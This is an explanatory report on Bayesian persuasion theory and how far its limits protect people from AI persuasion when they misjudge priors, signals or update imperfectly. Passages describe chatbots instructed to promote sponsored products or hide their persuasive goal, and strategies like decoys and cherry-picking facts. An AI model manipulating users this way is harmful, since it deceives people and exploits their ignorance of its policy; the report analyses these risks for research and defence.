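# How far Bayesian persuasion bounds limit AI manipulation when people do not update by Bayes' rule

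## What is Bayesian persuasion, and what does its cap limit?

Bayesian persuasion is a model from economics in which one party, the sender, tries to influence another's decision only by choosing what information the other will get. The receiver gets that information, may change her mind, and then acts. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) set out the model and applied it to litigators, lobbyists and salespeople. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) put language models in the sender's place and used the model to measure and train their persuasive skill.

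The model limits how far a sender can persuade a receiver, however clever the sender is. Suppose the receiver updates by Bayes' rule, starts from accurate odds, and knows how the sender chooses his messages. Then her average belief across all the messages he might send, weighted by how likely each is, equals the belief she started with. Any messages that make her more confident must be balanced by others that make her less so. If people met these conditions, even a superhuman AI could persuade them only so far by supplying information. People don't quite meet them, and it is harder to say how much of the limit still applies.

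### Beliefs, signals and Bayes' rule

The fact that the receiver is unsure about is the state: whether a defendant is guilty, say, or whether a drug works. Her probability for a state before she hears anything is her prior, and her probability afterwards is her posterior. In between comes a message. The sender's rule for producing messages, which fixes the probability of each message in each state, is the signal. (In everyday English a signal is the message itself. Here it is the whole rule, including the messages that could have come and did not.)

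Bayes' rule ties these together:

P(state | message) = P(message | state) × P(state) / P(message)

The vertical bar means "given". P(message) is the overall chance of that message, summed over all the states that could have produced it.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022), a set of lecture notes, illustrates Bayes' rule with a medical test. One person in a hundred has a condition, and the test comes back positive for 95% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. These two rates define the signal, and a positive result is a message. Out of 10,000 people, 95 sick people and 495 healthy people test positive, so the posterior probability of having the condition after a positive result is 95/590, or about 16%. A positive result is 19 times more likely in a sick person than in a healthy one, but a patient who tests positive is still probably healthy because so few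 people have the condition.

### The model

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's game, the sender and receiver start with the same prior. The sender picks a signal and publicly commits to it before anyone knows the state. The signal then produces a message. The receiver, who knows both the signal and the message, works out her posterior by Bayes' rule and takes the action that is best for her given that posterior. If two actions look equally good to her, she takes the one the sender prefers. The sender can influence her only through information, because he cannot pay her, threaten her or otherwise change what she gets from each action.

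Commitment means that the sender cannot change or hide the message once it exists. This is a strong assumption, but Kamenica and Gentzkow point to settings where it roughly holds. American prosecutors have a constitutional duty to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Major medical journals refuse to publish clinical trials that were not registered before enrolling patients. A school that adopts a coarse grading scale commits itself to giving employers limited information about each student.

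### The prosecutor and the judge

In their running example, the sender is a prosecutor and the receiver is a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts whenever she believes the probability that the defendant is guilty is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He designs the investigation (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, what to ask the expert witness) and is legally required to report the full outcome.

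If the prosecutor's investigation reveals nothing, the judge still puts the probability of guilt at 0.3 and acquits everyone. If it reveals everything, she convicts only the guilty, who are 30% of defendants. He can get more convictions with an investigation that reveals only part of the truth.

Liang explains how with an example of ten defendants, three guilty and seven innocent, sorted into two bins. A fully revealing investigation puts the guilty in a "convict" bin and the innocent in an "acquit" bin. If the prosecutor moves one innocent defendant into the convict bin, 75% of that bin is guilty, and the judge, who cannot tell its members apart, still convicts them all. Moving a second lowers the share to 60%, and a third lowers it to 50%, the lowest share at which she convicts. A fourth would lower it to three in seven, about 43%, and she would acquit everyone in the bin. So the prosecutor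 stops at three, and the judge convicts six of the ten defendants.

As a signal, with messages g (for guilty) and i (for innocent), the same plan looks like this:

| Defendant | Chance of message g | Chance of message i |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 1 | 0 |
| Innocent | 3/7 | 4/7 |

The judge receives message g with probability 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. By Bayes' rule, her posterior probability of guilt is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 after g and 0 after i. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent, that half of those she convicts are innocent, and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She has no better option, given what she learns. Her average belief is still 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as her prior.

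The arithmetic also explains why the prosecutor's best investigation leaves the judge certain of innocence when she acquits, but only just confident enough to convict when she finds the defendant guilty. Acquitting a guilty defendant would lose the prosecutor a conviction. If the judge were more confident than she needed to be when she convicted, the prosecutor could have had another innocent defendant convicted too.

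### The average-belief cap

The average stayed at 0.3 for a reason that has nothing to do with courts. Take any state and any signal, and add up the receiver's posteriors, each weighted by how often its message occurs:

Σ P(message) × P(state | message) = Σ P(message and state) = P(state)

The first step is the definition of a conditional probability. The second holds because some message always arrives (silence counts as one), so the joint probabilities add up to the prior. A Bayesian receiver's posteriors, averaged over all messages and states, therefore equal her prior. This is the average-belief cap. Economists call the property Bayes-plausibility, or say that beliefs are a martingale. Liang explains it intuitively by saying that someone who expects new information to raise her estimate should have raised it already.

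The cap applies to the average belief across all states and messages, so the average within a single state can be far from the prior. Under the prosecutor's plan, the judge's average posterior is 0.5 when the defendant is guilty, well above her prior of 0.3, and 3/7 × 0.5, or about 0.21, when the defendant is innocent. Weighted 30 to 70, these average to 0.3. So if an experimenter picks one question with a fixed answer and finds that a persuader moved most people towards that answer, the result does not show that the cap was broken.

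The cap limits how often a sender can bring about a strong belief. The judge's posteriors must average 0.3, her prior. If some fraction of cases leave her at 0.5 or higher, those cases contribute at least half that fraction to the average, so the fraction cannot exceed 0.3/0.5, or 60%. No investigation can therefore yield a higher conviction rate than the one above. In general, a Bayesian receiver reaches a posterior of t or higher with probability at most the prior divided by t. A judge who required 90% certainty would convict at most a third of defendants. The sender still has plenty of room to choose which beliefs to produce and when.

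How much room follows from the converse, which Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove: any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior can come from some signal, provided that the prior gives every state some chance. The proof is a recipe. List the posteriors wanted and how often each should occur, then set

P(message | state) = (posterior for that state after the message) × (how often the message should occur) / (prior for that state)

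The prosecutor wants a posterior of 0.5 in 60% of cases, so the probability of message g is 0.5 × 0.6/0.3 = 1 for a guilty defendant and 0.5 × 0.6/0.7 = 3/7 for an innocent one, as in the table. In each state, the probabilities of the messages sum to one because the posteriors average to the prior. Bayesian rationality therefore puts no restriction on what the receiver can come to believe other than that average. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the sender loses nothing by replacing his messages with recommended actions, which the receiver will follow because doing so is in her interest.

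### Concavification

Together, the cap and its converse allow the sender's problem to be solved by drawing a graph. The horizontal axis shows the judge's probability of guilt, and the vertical axis shows the prosecutor's payoff. The payoff is 0 when the probability is below 0.5 and 1 when it is 0.5 or higher.

Suppose a signal splits the judge's prior of 0.3 into two posteriors, each corresponding to a point on the payoff curve. Because of the cap, the prosecutor's average payoff is the height at 0.3 of the straight line joining those points. By the converse, he can use any line whose ends lie on the curve on either side of the prior, so his best choice is the line that is highest at 0.3. Repeating this for every possible prior traces out the lowest concave curve (one that never bends upwards) lying on or above the payoff curve. Finding the sender's best payoff this way is called concavification.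 Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler had used the same construction earlier for repeated games in which one player knows something the other doesn't.

In the courtroom example, the new curve rises in a straight line from 0 at a prior of 0 to 1 at a prior of 0.5, then stays at 1. Below 0.5 its height is twice the prior, so a prior of 0.3 gives 0.6. Above 0.5 the two curves coincide, because the judge would convict anyway and the prosecutor gains nothing from an investigation.

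The sender does best to reveal nothing if the payoff curve is already concave, and everything if it is convex, bending upwards throughout. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a lobbyist who can commission a study for a well-meaning politician. The lobbyist's ideal policy is a weighted mixture of the truly best policy and some fixed, extreme target. However extreme the target is, the lobbyist should commission a fully revealing study if the truly best policy gets more than half the weight, and no study if it gets less.

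Industry-funded research doesn't fit this simple example well, because it often seems to favor whoever paid for it. Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge this and offer three possible explanations: the payoffs may differ from those in the example, the lobbyists may be unable to commit to leaving the results alone, or the intended audience may not be fully rational. They end the paper by saying that if persuasion systematically harms the people it targets, limited rationality is a likely cause.

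### What the cap assumes

The two-line proof assumes that the receiver follows Bayes' rule, shares the sender's prior, and correctly understands how the sender chooses messages. The courtroom numbers show what happens when each assumption fails.

If the judge overreacts slightly to g and forms a belief of 0.6 when Bayes' rule gives 0.5, her average belief is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, above her prior. If she underreacted to g, the average would fall below her prior. De Clippel and Zhang (2020) note in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* that the worst receiver for a sender is a stubborn one who never updates, and the best is a gullible one who adopts any belief he suggests. Many documented biases fall between these extremes. For a large class of them, the size of the effect is given by a distortion function, a fixed mapping from the correct posterior to the one a person actually forms.

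The shared prior is an easier assumption to overlook. Imagine that half of all defendants are guilty, while the judge believes that 30% are. A fully revealing investigation makes her certain of guilt in half the cases and of innocence in the rest, so her average belief in guilt rises from 30% to 50%. She updated correctly and nobody misled her; the evidence corrected a mistaken prior. An AI system with better data than its user may often be in the prosecutor's position, so a rise in the user's average belief is by itself poor evidence of manipulation. De Clippel and Zhang observe that, from the sender's side, a Bayesian with a different prior behaves like someone who doesn't follow Bayes' rule.

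The cap fails by far the most when the receiver is wrong about the signal. Suppose the prosecutor runs his usual investigation, which returns g for three in seven innocent defendants, but the judge believes it is fully revealing. Every g now makes her certain of guilt. She still convicts 60% of defendants, but her average belief in guilt is 0.6, twice her prior. If the prosecutor notices her mistake, he can return g for everybody and raise her average belief to 1. The theorem doesn't cover this case because the judge applies Bayes' rule correctly, but to a signal that doesn't exist.

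This assumption looks the shakiest of the three for conversations with AI. To know a chatbot's signal, a user would have to know what it would have written had the facts been different. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) makes the related point that with free-form text, even writing the signal down is intractable, let alone computing exact Bayesian updates from it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that people may be mistaken about how an AI system works. The designers of such systems do not fully understand them either, so users cannot count on someone else to work out the signal for them.

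Cheng and You acknowledge that real persuasion may depart from the model's assumptions. In their experiments, the receivers were language models too, standing in for roughly Bayesian people. As a check, 45 human annotators read 149 transcripts, and their judgements suggested that the receivers had updated in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. This is some evidence that the stand-ins behave sensibly, but the check could not show whether the cap would hold for a person in the same position.

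The cap does not require the sender to commit to a signal. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that he gains no more in any other communication game than in theirs, even if he is free to lie. In the equilibrium of such a game, the receiver has correctly worked out his policy, including his lies, and discounts his messages accordingly, so her posteriors still average to her prior. Commitment explains why she would know the signal. Because the cap depends on that knowledge, it may fail even for a scrupulously truthful sender if she has misjudged his policy.

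### What counts as manipulation

In this model, manipulation can be defined as influence that works through errors in updating or through a false belief about how messages are chosen. The prosecutor's original plan is self-serving but not manipulative, because the judge knows the plan and reasons correctly about it. The same plan is manipulative if it works because she wrongly believes the investigation is fully revealing. Correcting someone's mistaken prior with honest evidence is not manipulation, however much it changes their beliefs.

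Other sources define manipulation differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines it as deliberately getting around or degrading a person's capacity to reason, and treats the attempt as a harm even when it fails. European law is narrower. According to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* page, the EU AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation applies only if a manipulative technique materially distorts behaviour and also causes harm or is reasonably likely to. Philosophers often use broader definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) covers accounts that include nagging and emotional blackmail,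 which may involve no false belief. It also raises the possibility that merely selecting which true facts to present can be manipulative, which would make the prosecutor a manipulator.

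## What can a persuader still do to a perfectly Bayesian person?

A persuader can change what a perfectly Bayesian person does without changing her average belief. The prosecutor leaves the judge's average belief in guilt unchanged but gets three in seven innocent defendants convicted, because he only has to raise her belief to 50% for her to convict.

A sender can raise a Bayesian person's belief from a prior of p to t or higher with probability at most p/t, so this limit protects her less if she acts at a lower level of belief. If she starts at 1% and acts only at 90%, the sender succeeds with probability at most 1/90. But people also act on small probabilities. If a parent thinks there is a 1% chance that a medicine is dangerous and would refuse it at 2%, a sender can get her to refuse it half the time, even though she makes no mistake in her reasoning.

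The p/t limit counts true claims along with false ones. For false claims alone there is a tighter limit. When a Bayesian is at least 90% sure of things, she is right at least 90% of the time, so for every false claim she accepts at that level she accepts at least nine true ones. The supply of true claims therefore limits how many false ones a sender can slip in among them:

P(belief of t or higher | claim is false) ≤ [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [t / (1 − t)]

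The right-hand side is the prior odds divided by the odds the receiver requires. For the judge, the prior odds of guilt are 3 to 7 and the required odds are even, so the limit is 3/7, which the prosecutor achieves. If the judge required 90% certainty, or odds of 9 to 1, the prosecutor could get at most one in 21 innocent defendants convicted.

The prosecutor can allow for a hesitant judge and lose few convictions. His plan leaves her at exactly 50%, where the slightest hesitation would lead her to acquit, but if he aims for 51% instead, she still convicts 59% of defendants. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (2023) proves more generally that, under a natural condition, a sender can do almost as well against a receiver who only approximately picks her best action, even if her mistakes are the worst possible ones for him.

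The investigation doesn't make the judge any less accurate. If she had acquitted all ten defendants, she would have decided seven cases correctly. With the investigation she still decides seven correctly, convicting three guilty defendants and acquitting four innocent ones. A Bayesian who has an accurate prior and knows the signal can't expect to do worse by looking at a message, since she could always ignore it. But the judge's three errors are now imprisoning innocent defendants instead of freeing guilty ones.

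### When the truth is fixed

The cap holds on average across everything that might have been true. But an AI system may discuss whether a vaccine causes a disease with millions of people, and the true answer is the same in every conversation. A companion result for this case is that when a claim is true, a Bayesian's expected belief in it is never below her prior.

The proof is short if it starts from a ratio that Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, take from Bayes' rule. Call the receiver's prior p and her posterior after some message q. That message is q/p times as likely when the claim is true as it is overall. Weighting each posterior accordingly gives

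average belief if the claim is true = Σ P(message) × (q/p) × q = (average of q²) / p

The average of q² is at least the square of the average of q, and the cap fixes the average of q at p. The result is therefore at least p²/p, which is p. It equals p only when the signal carries no information about the claim.

By the formula, the judge's average belief in guilt is 0.15/0.3, or 0.5, when the defendant is guilty, up from 0.3. Her average belief in innocence is 0.55/0.7, or about 0.79, when the defendant is innocent, up from 0.7. The prosecutor therefore moves her towards the truth on average in both states, even though he cares only about convictions.

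So no sender, whatever his intentions, can move a fully informed Bayesian audience towards a falsehood on average. In *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, Francetich and Kreps (2014) proved this a different way. None of the many economists and statisticians they asked knew the result, although I. J. Good had published a stronger version in 1965 and credited it to Alan Turing.

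The words "on average" matter here, as an example in Francetich and Kreps's paper shows. Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that a die is loaded, in which case it shows a five on one throw in five instead of one in six. If the die is loaded, she still throws something else four times in five, which lowers her belief that it is loaded to 9.6%. A five raises her belief to 11.8%, so the average is just above 10%. Most of an audience can therefore move away from the truth as long as a minority moves further towards it, which might be enough for a sender who needs to persuade only a majority.

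Hart and Rinott caution that when a claim could be true in more than one way, belief in it can fall, on average, in one of the cases that make it true. In their example it falls by about one percentage point, but it can fall much further. Suppose a doctor thinks a drug is equally likely to work for everyone, only for older patients, or for nobody, so she gives it a two-thirds chance of working for somebody. A competitor then openly pays for a trial in young adults. If the drug works only for older patients, the trial finds no effect, and her belief that it works for somebody drops to one half. Her belief in the exact truth has risen from a third to a half, as the theorem requires. But her belief that the drug works for somebody, which is also true, has fallen, so an honest trial has misled her if that belief is all anyone measures.

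### When sender and receiver start from different beliefs

The result about true claims holds for any prior that gives the truth some chance, so a user with badly mistaken starting beliefs keeps that protection. The p/t limit, however, can fail when the prior is wrong. Suppose that only 10% of defendants are guilty but the judge believes that 30% are. Message g still raises her belief in guilt to 50%, so she still convicts. She convicts 49% of all defendants, and nearly four in five of those she convicts are innocent. With an accurate prior, she would have convicted at most 20% of defendants.

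Mistaken priors can also hurt the sender. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024) considers a receiver who overlooks the connection between two sides of a problem, for example in corporate consulting. The sender benefits if this makes the receiver overestimate how often they want the same action, and loses if it makes her underestimate it.

A sender who knows that he and the receiver disagree can design evidence around the disagreement. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, give the example of a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project. Her effort equals her estimate of its benefit, and they start with these beliefs:

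| Benefit of the project | Politician's probability | Bureaucrat's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 5% | 50% |

The politician estimates the benefit at 1.1, and the bureaucrat estimates it at 1.7. He expects full disclosure to bring her estimate down to 1.1. His best plan is a pilot study that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it isn't, she rules out that middle value and her estimate rises to 1.83. He thinks this is 90% likely, so he expects her estimate to average 1.8 after the pilot. Both understand the study perfectly and update correctly, yet he expects it to move her estimate further from his own.

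If the true benefit is 1, the pilot raises the bureaucrat's belief that it is 1 from 10% to 17%, so the result about true claims still holds. But the pilot also raises her belief that the benefit is 2 from 50% to 83%, and her overall estimate gets worse.

This isn't possible with simpler evidence. In *Information Validates the Prior*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) study signals in which higher messages always point towards higher states, and priors that differ in a similarly orderly way. Each party then expects information to move the other's average estimate towards its own, but not past it, and more informative signals to move it further. These conditions always hold when there are only two states. So an AI adviser that gives a claim a 20% chance can't expect to make a user who starts at 50% more confident of it. In such a case the sender prefers less informative evidence, as Kartik, Lee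 and Suen point out, and may do best to provide none.

The politician's pilot gets around this because "not 1.5" makes both higher and lower values more likely. An adviser could do much the same by truthfully telling someone who already expects an investment to soar that it will either soar or collapse.

### When the receiver doesn't know the AI's policy

Alonso and Câmara assume that both sides agree on how likely each result is in each state. Without that assumption, even the result about true claims fails. If the defendant is innocent and the judge wrongly believes that the prosecutor's investigation always reveals the truth, her belief in innocence falls on average from 0.7 to about 0.57.

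A sender can also take advantage of a receiver who only partly understands his strategy. *Persuasion with endogenous misspecified beliefs* (Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen, 2021) studies a receiver who knows how the sender chooses his messages but not how he redacts them, and who interprets the redacted version using only what she knows. A user might be in a similar position if she knows which sources a chatbot consults but not what it leaves out of its summaries.

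The judge can be right about everything and still be vulnerable if she can't tell one sender from another. Suppose half of all prosecutors reveal everything and half scheme, and the judge knows this. Message g is now more credible, because the honest prosecutors never return it for an innocent defendant. The schemers can therefore return g for six in seven innocent defendants, twice as many as before, and she will still convict. The overall conviction rate is 60%, as the cap allows, but the honest prosecutors get 30% and the schemers 90%. If no more than three in seven prosecutors scheme, the schemers can get all their defendants convicted.

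The same arithmetic applies to a market in which most chatbots are honest and a few serve an undisclosed sponsor. The cap holds for chatbots as a group but may hardly constrain the dishonest ones, even if users know exactly how common dishonest ones are.

Users probably know much less than that. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a position on one of 60 policy issues, and presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. Participants therefore had some reason to expect one-sided arguments. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent label saying the content was AI-generated made practically no difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew. When participants also saw the chatbot's actual instructions, including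 the one to hide its persuasive goal, support rose by only 6.3 points. If they had already allowed for how the chatbot chose its arguments, reading its instructions should have changed little. The experiment can't show whether they then discounted the arguments by the right amount, since some may simply have resented the concealment.

Shoppers seem to notice even less. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 e-book readers chose from a catalogue where a random fifth of the books were "sponsored". When a chatbot was instructed to promote these books, 61.2% of participants chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used an ordinary search page. Only 22.3% of that chatbot group reported noticing any bias. When the chatbot was also instructed to hide its intent, fewer participants chose a sponsored book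 (40.7%), and only 14.6% reported noticing bias.

An explicit warning and "Sponsored" labels lowered the 61.2% only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The shoppers may not have been wrong to choose sponsored books. These books were selected at random, so they were no worse than the others on average, and a shopper could sensibly take one that sounded good. The experiments are better evidence that people don't know a chatbot's policy than that their ignorance harmed them.

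Users also can't easily look the policy up. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) gave 13 AI companies an average of about 40 points out of 100 for openness, down from 58 in 2024, though they changed some of the criteria and companies in between. Much of the index covers topics such as training data and computing power, and users could not learn a chatbot's policy even from a perfect score.

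### How much a self-interested adviser can help

Even a user who knows how an AI adviser chooses its messages may gain little from it if its goals differ from hers. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) models an AI that knows the answers to n yes-or-no questions. The user gets a point for each question she answers correctly, and the AI gets a point for each question she answers "yes". She knows how the AI chooses its messages and how likely each combination of answers is.

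Without advice, her expected score is R₀. If the AI follows a policy that is best for itself, her expected score is at most (n + R₀)/2, so the AI closes at most half the gap between R₀ and a perfect score of n. With ten questions and an unaided score of six, she can't expect more than eight. Since she can always expect to get at least half the answers right unaided, the advice can raise her expected score by a factor of at most 3/2.

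The proof uses the fact that every false "yes" gives the AI a point and takes one from the user, so a high score for the AI limits hers. Yachbes and Tardos show that the AI can always score fairly well by using a decoy. It draws a second set of answers at random from the prior and shows her both sets without saying which is real. She gives each a 50% chance of being real and, with ties broken in the AI's favor, answers "yes" wherever either set has a "yes". The AI's expected score is then at least halfway from the expected number of true yeses to the maximum set by the p/t limit. Its best policy must score at least as high, which gives the bound on the user's score.

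Often she gains nothing. If the questions are independent, the AI can treat each one as the prosecutor treats each defendant, and her score stays at R₀, just as the judge's accuracy stayed at 70%. If they are nearly independent, her gain is small. Correlation between the answers helps her because a message about one question also reveals information about another. In a six-question example by Yachbes and Tardos, her score rises from 3.1 to 3.9, a factor of 39/31, or about 1.26. The maximum factor is therefore between 1.26 and 1.5.

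These numbers are upper limits on how much the AI can help her, and it may not help her at all. They depend on a simple scoring rule and on an AI that knows every answer. Yachbes and Tardos leave the case of an AI with partial knowledge to future work.

### The work of finding persuasive facts

So far we have assumed that the sender can find his best plan without effort. In the model of *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024), the sender has a list of facts and looks for a selection that would raise the receiver's belief in some claim to a given level. This problem is NP-complete, so he can quickly check whether a particular selection works, but no known method quickly finds one in every case. In the worst case, the work can grow exponentially with the number of facts.

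The search is hard because each fact can change what the others imply, so the sender can't just collect the facts that look helpful individually. Wojtowicz proves this by showing that any fast method for the search would also give a fast way to solve exact cover, a problem known to be NP-complete. In exact cover, the task is to choose from a collection of overlapping sets some that together contain every item exactly once.

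An argument made entirely from public facts can persuade people, perhaps because finding it takes work they have not done, while checking it takes little. It would not persuade a perfectly Bayesian person who knew those facts, because she would already have drawn every conclusion that follows from them.

The receiver in Wojtowicz's model also updates only on the facts the sender reports, ignoring that he chose to report those and leave out the rest. She therefore misunderstands his signal, and the cap doesn't protect her.

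AI makes it cheaper to search for a persuasive selection of facts, which lawyers, lobbyists and advertisers have had to pay skilled people to do. The theorem offers limited reassurance because it concerns the hardest cases. Wojtowicz notes that cherry-picking is easy when the facts are like independent measurements of one quantity, since the sender can report only the high ones. The sender also may not need the best selection, only one that works.

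Extra computing power does not change the p/t limit for a receiver who knows the sender's policy and can work out what it implies. It only helps the sender get closer to that limit. Other receivers could use AI to search for omitted facts that point the other way, which is the same kind of problem as the sender's. That would help only if they can get those facts and the AI isn't working for the sender.

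## How do people's belief updates depart from Bayes' rule in experiments?

So far the receiver has followed Bayes' rule, even when she was wrong about the prior or the signal. Real people often don't follow it. In experiments they usually update their beliefs too little, but they also update too much in fairly predictable circumstances.

Most of the evidence comes from one task, which the psychologist Ward Edwards and his students used in the 1960s. An experimenter tells the participant that urn A holds 70 red balls and 30 blue ones, and urn B holds 30 red and 70 blue. A coin toss picks one urn, and the experimenter draws a ball from it. The participant sees the ball but not the urn, and says how likely it is that the ball came from urn A.

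In the report's terms, the urn is the state, the coin toss fixes the prior, and the mix of balls in each urn defines the signal. The participant knows the prior and the mix in each urn, so if her answer differs from the one Bayes' rule gives, the cause is an error in updating rather than a different prior or a misunderstood sender.

### The Grether model

In 1980 the economist David Grether introduced a formula that summarises such answers with two numbers:

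posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^β × (prior odds)^α

The odds are for urn A against urn B. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the message if the urn is A, divided by its probability if the urn is B, so for a red ball the ratio is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. Under Bayes' rule, α and β both equal 1. Someone with β below 1 infers too little from the message (underinference), and someone with β above 1 infers too much (overinference). Someone with α below 1 gives too little weight to the prior (base-rate neglect).

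Taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight line:

log(posterior odds) = β × log(likelihood ratio) + α × log(prior odds)

Researchers can therefore vary the urns and the prior, collect many answers, and estimate α and β by regression. If the urns are equally likely, the last term is zero, so any error must come from β. If the message is equally likely under both urns, any error must come from α.

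The table gives one worked update for each of the main errors. The urns are equally likely unless otherwise noted, and I is the likelihood ratio of a single red ball, 7/3. The values of α and β are illustrative.

| Error | What the person computes | Example | Bayes' rule | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underinference | prior odds × I^β, with β = 0.7 | One red ball | 70% | 64% |
| Overinference | prior odds × I^β, with β = 1.5 | One red ball | 70% | 78% |
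| Conservatism | a point between the prior and the correct posterior, here halfway | One red ball | 70% | 60% |
| Base-rate neglect | (prior odds)^α × I, with α = 0.6 | One red ball, when urn A had a 10% chance | 21% | 38% |
| Correlation neglect | prior odds × I², though only one ball was drawn | Two people report the same red ball | 70% | 84% |
| Selection neglect | prior odds × I⁵, ignoring five blue balls | The sender draws ten balls and shows only the five red ones | 50% | 99% |

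Someone who neglects correlation or selection may apply Bayes' rule correctly, but she mistakes correlated signals for independent ones or selected evidence for a representative sample. Her conclusions can be much further wrong than those of someone who only gives the evidence the wrong weight.

### What the pooled experiments found

In a long review of this literature, Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, combined the results of many urn experiments. These are his average estimates:

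| How participants saw the evidence | β | α |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| All at once, with pay for accuracy | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| A single ball | 0.70 | not estimated |
| A single ball, with pay for accuracy | 0.86 | not estimated |
| One piece at a time, with a new answer after each | 0.53 | 0.88 |

Underinference was "by far the dominant direction of bias". This surprised Benjamin, since most of us can think of people who jump to conclusions. Base-rate neglect was also common. People can make both errors at once by giving too little weight to both the prior and the evidence, which α and β measure separately.

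Much of the shortfall in β comes from large samples, so a β of 0.20 understates how much people respond to small ones. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people about two decks of cards, one with two thirds of its cards marked "a" and the other with one third. When four of six drawn cards were marked "a", the probability of the first deck was 80%, and the median answer was 68%. When 40 of 60 were marked "a", the probability was 99.9999%, and the median answer was 70%. The implied β falls from 0.54 to 0.06. These people apparently looked at the proportion of cards marked "a" and ignored how many cards were drawn. Other experiments found that people do allow for sample size, though by much less than they should.

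The two errors can partly cancel. In the medical test example from the first section, a positive result should raise a patient's 1% chance of having the condition to 16%. With α at 0.60 and no other error, she would put it at 55%, but with β at 0.70 as well, she would put it at 33%. The estimates of α and β come from different sets of problems, so this is only an illustration, but it explains how someone can give a test result too little weight and still be far too alarmed by it.

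People's final beliefs also depend on how the evidence is divided up. A Bayesian reaches the same belief whether she sees ten signals together or one after another. In an experiment by Suzanne Shu and George Wu, people who saw ten signals one at a time ended with different beliefs from people who saw the same ten in groups of two or five. Several studies found that the earliest signals in a sequence influenced people more than the middle ones, and several others found the same for the latest signals.

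### Weak and strong evidence

The finding that people update their beliefs too little depends partly on which urns researchers chose. In the earlier experiments with one ball and two mirror-image urns, the more common colour always made up at least 60% of each urn, so a single ball was fairly strong evidence.

Earlier work had hinted that weaker evidence might make people too confident. Dale Griffin and Tversky gave people samples from pairs of sources that were either very different or nearly alike. For one sample, the median answer was 90% when the sources were very different, where the correct answer was 99.9%, and 85% when they were nearly alike, where the correct answer was 80%. People adjusted far too little for the quality of the evidence, so they were too cautious when the sources were very different and too confident when they were nearly alike.

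In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) propose, and directly test, the idea that people can usually tell which way a piece of news points but are unsure how strong it is. A sensible person will then shift her estimate of its strength towards a middling value, so she makes too much of weak news and too little of strong news.

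In their first experiment, 500 online participants each saw single cards from one of two decks. The signal's precision, which is the share of the more common suit, ranged from just over 50% to about 95%. Participants overinferred when the precision was below 64% and underinferred when it was above. They treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two thirds as strong. When the two decks were identical, so the card carried no information, 96% of answers were exactly 50%, so people weren't changing their answers just because they had seen a card.

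Augenblick and colleagues summarise the pattern by measuring strength as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, ignoring its sign:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

By Bayes' rule, a card with a precision of 0.55 should leave someone at 55%, but by this formula she ends at about 56.5%. A card with a precision of 0.90 leaves her at about 83% instead of 90%. Overinference from the weaker card is therefore only about 1.5 percentage points, though it would matter more if someone received a great many weak messages.

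A second experiment, with another 500 people, varied the prior as well and found the crossover at 0.68. In the third, the researchers asked 500 basketball fans how likely a team was to win after it made or missed a shot. The fans received no likelihoods, so they had to rely on what they knew about basketball. The researchers compared their answers with those of a calculator built on data from past games. The fans gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times the correct weight and fourth-quarter shots less than two thirds of it, switching from overreaction to underreaction around the third quarter.

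The researchers then turned to betting and financial markets, where nobody knows the correct posterior. They used a test that follows from the average-belief cap. Write p₀ for today's belief and p₁ for tomorrow's. A Bayesian's p₁ averages to p₀, and therefore

average of (p₁ − p₀)² = p₀(1 − p₀) − average of p₁(1 − p₁)

The quantity p(1 − p) measures uncertainty, which is largest at 50% and zero at certainty. Under the equation, a Bayesian's beliefs move, on average, exactly as much as their uncertainty falls. If people's beliefs move more than that, they are reacting to news that contains little information.

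The beliefs implied by more than five million bets on about 260,000 sporting events moved too much early in games and too little near the end, in all five sports. Prices of options on the S&P 500 share index showed a similar pattern over roughly 20 years. They moved too much until about two weeks before the options expired, after which the excess disappeared or reversed. This is weaker evidence about individual people, because prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk and because base-rate neglect can cause excess movement too. But it suggests that the pattern isn't confined to card puzzles.

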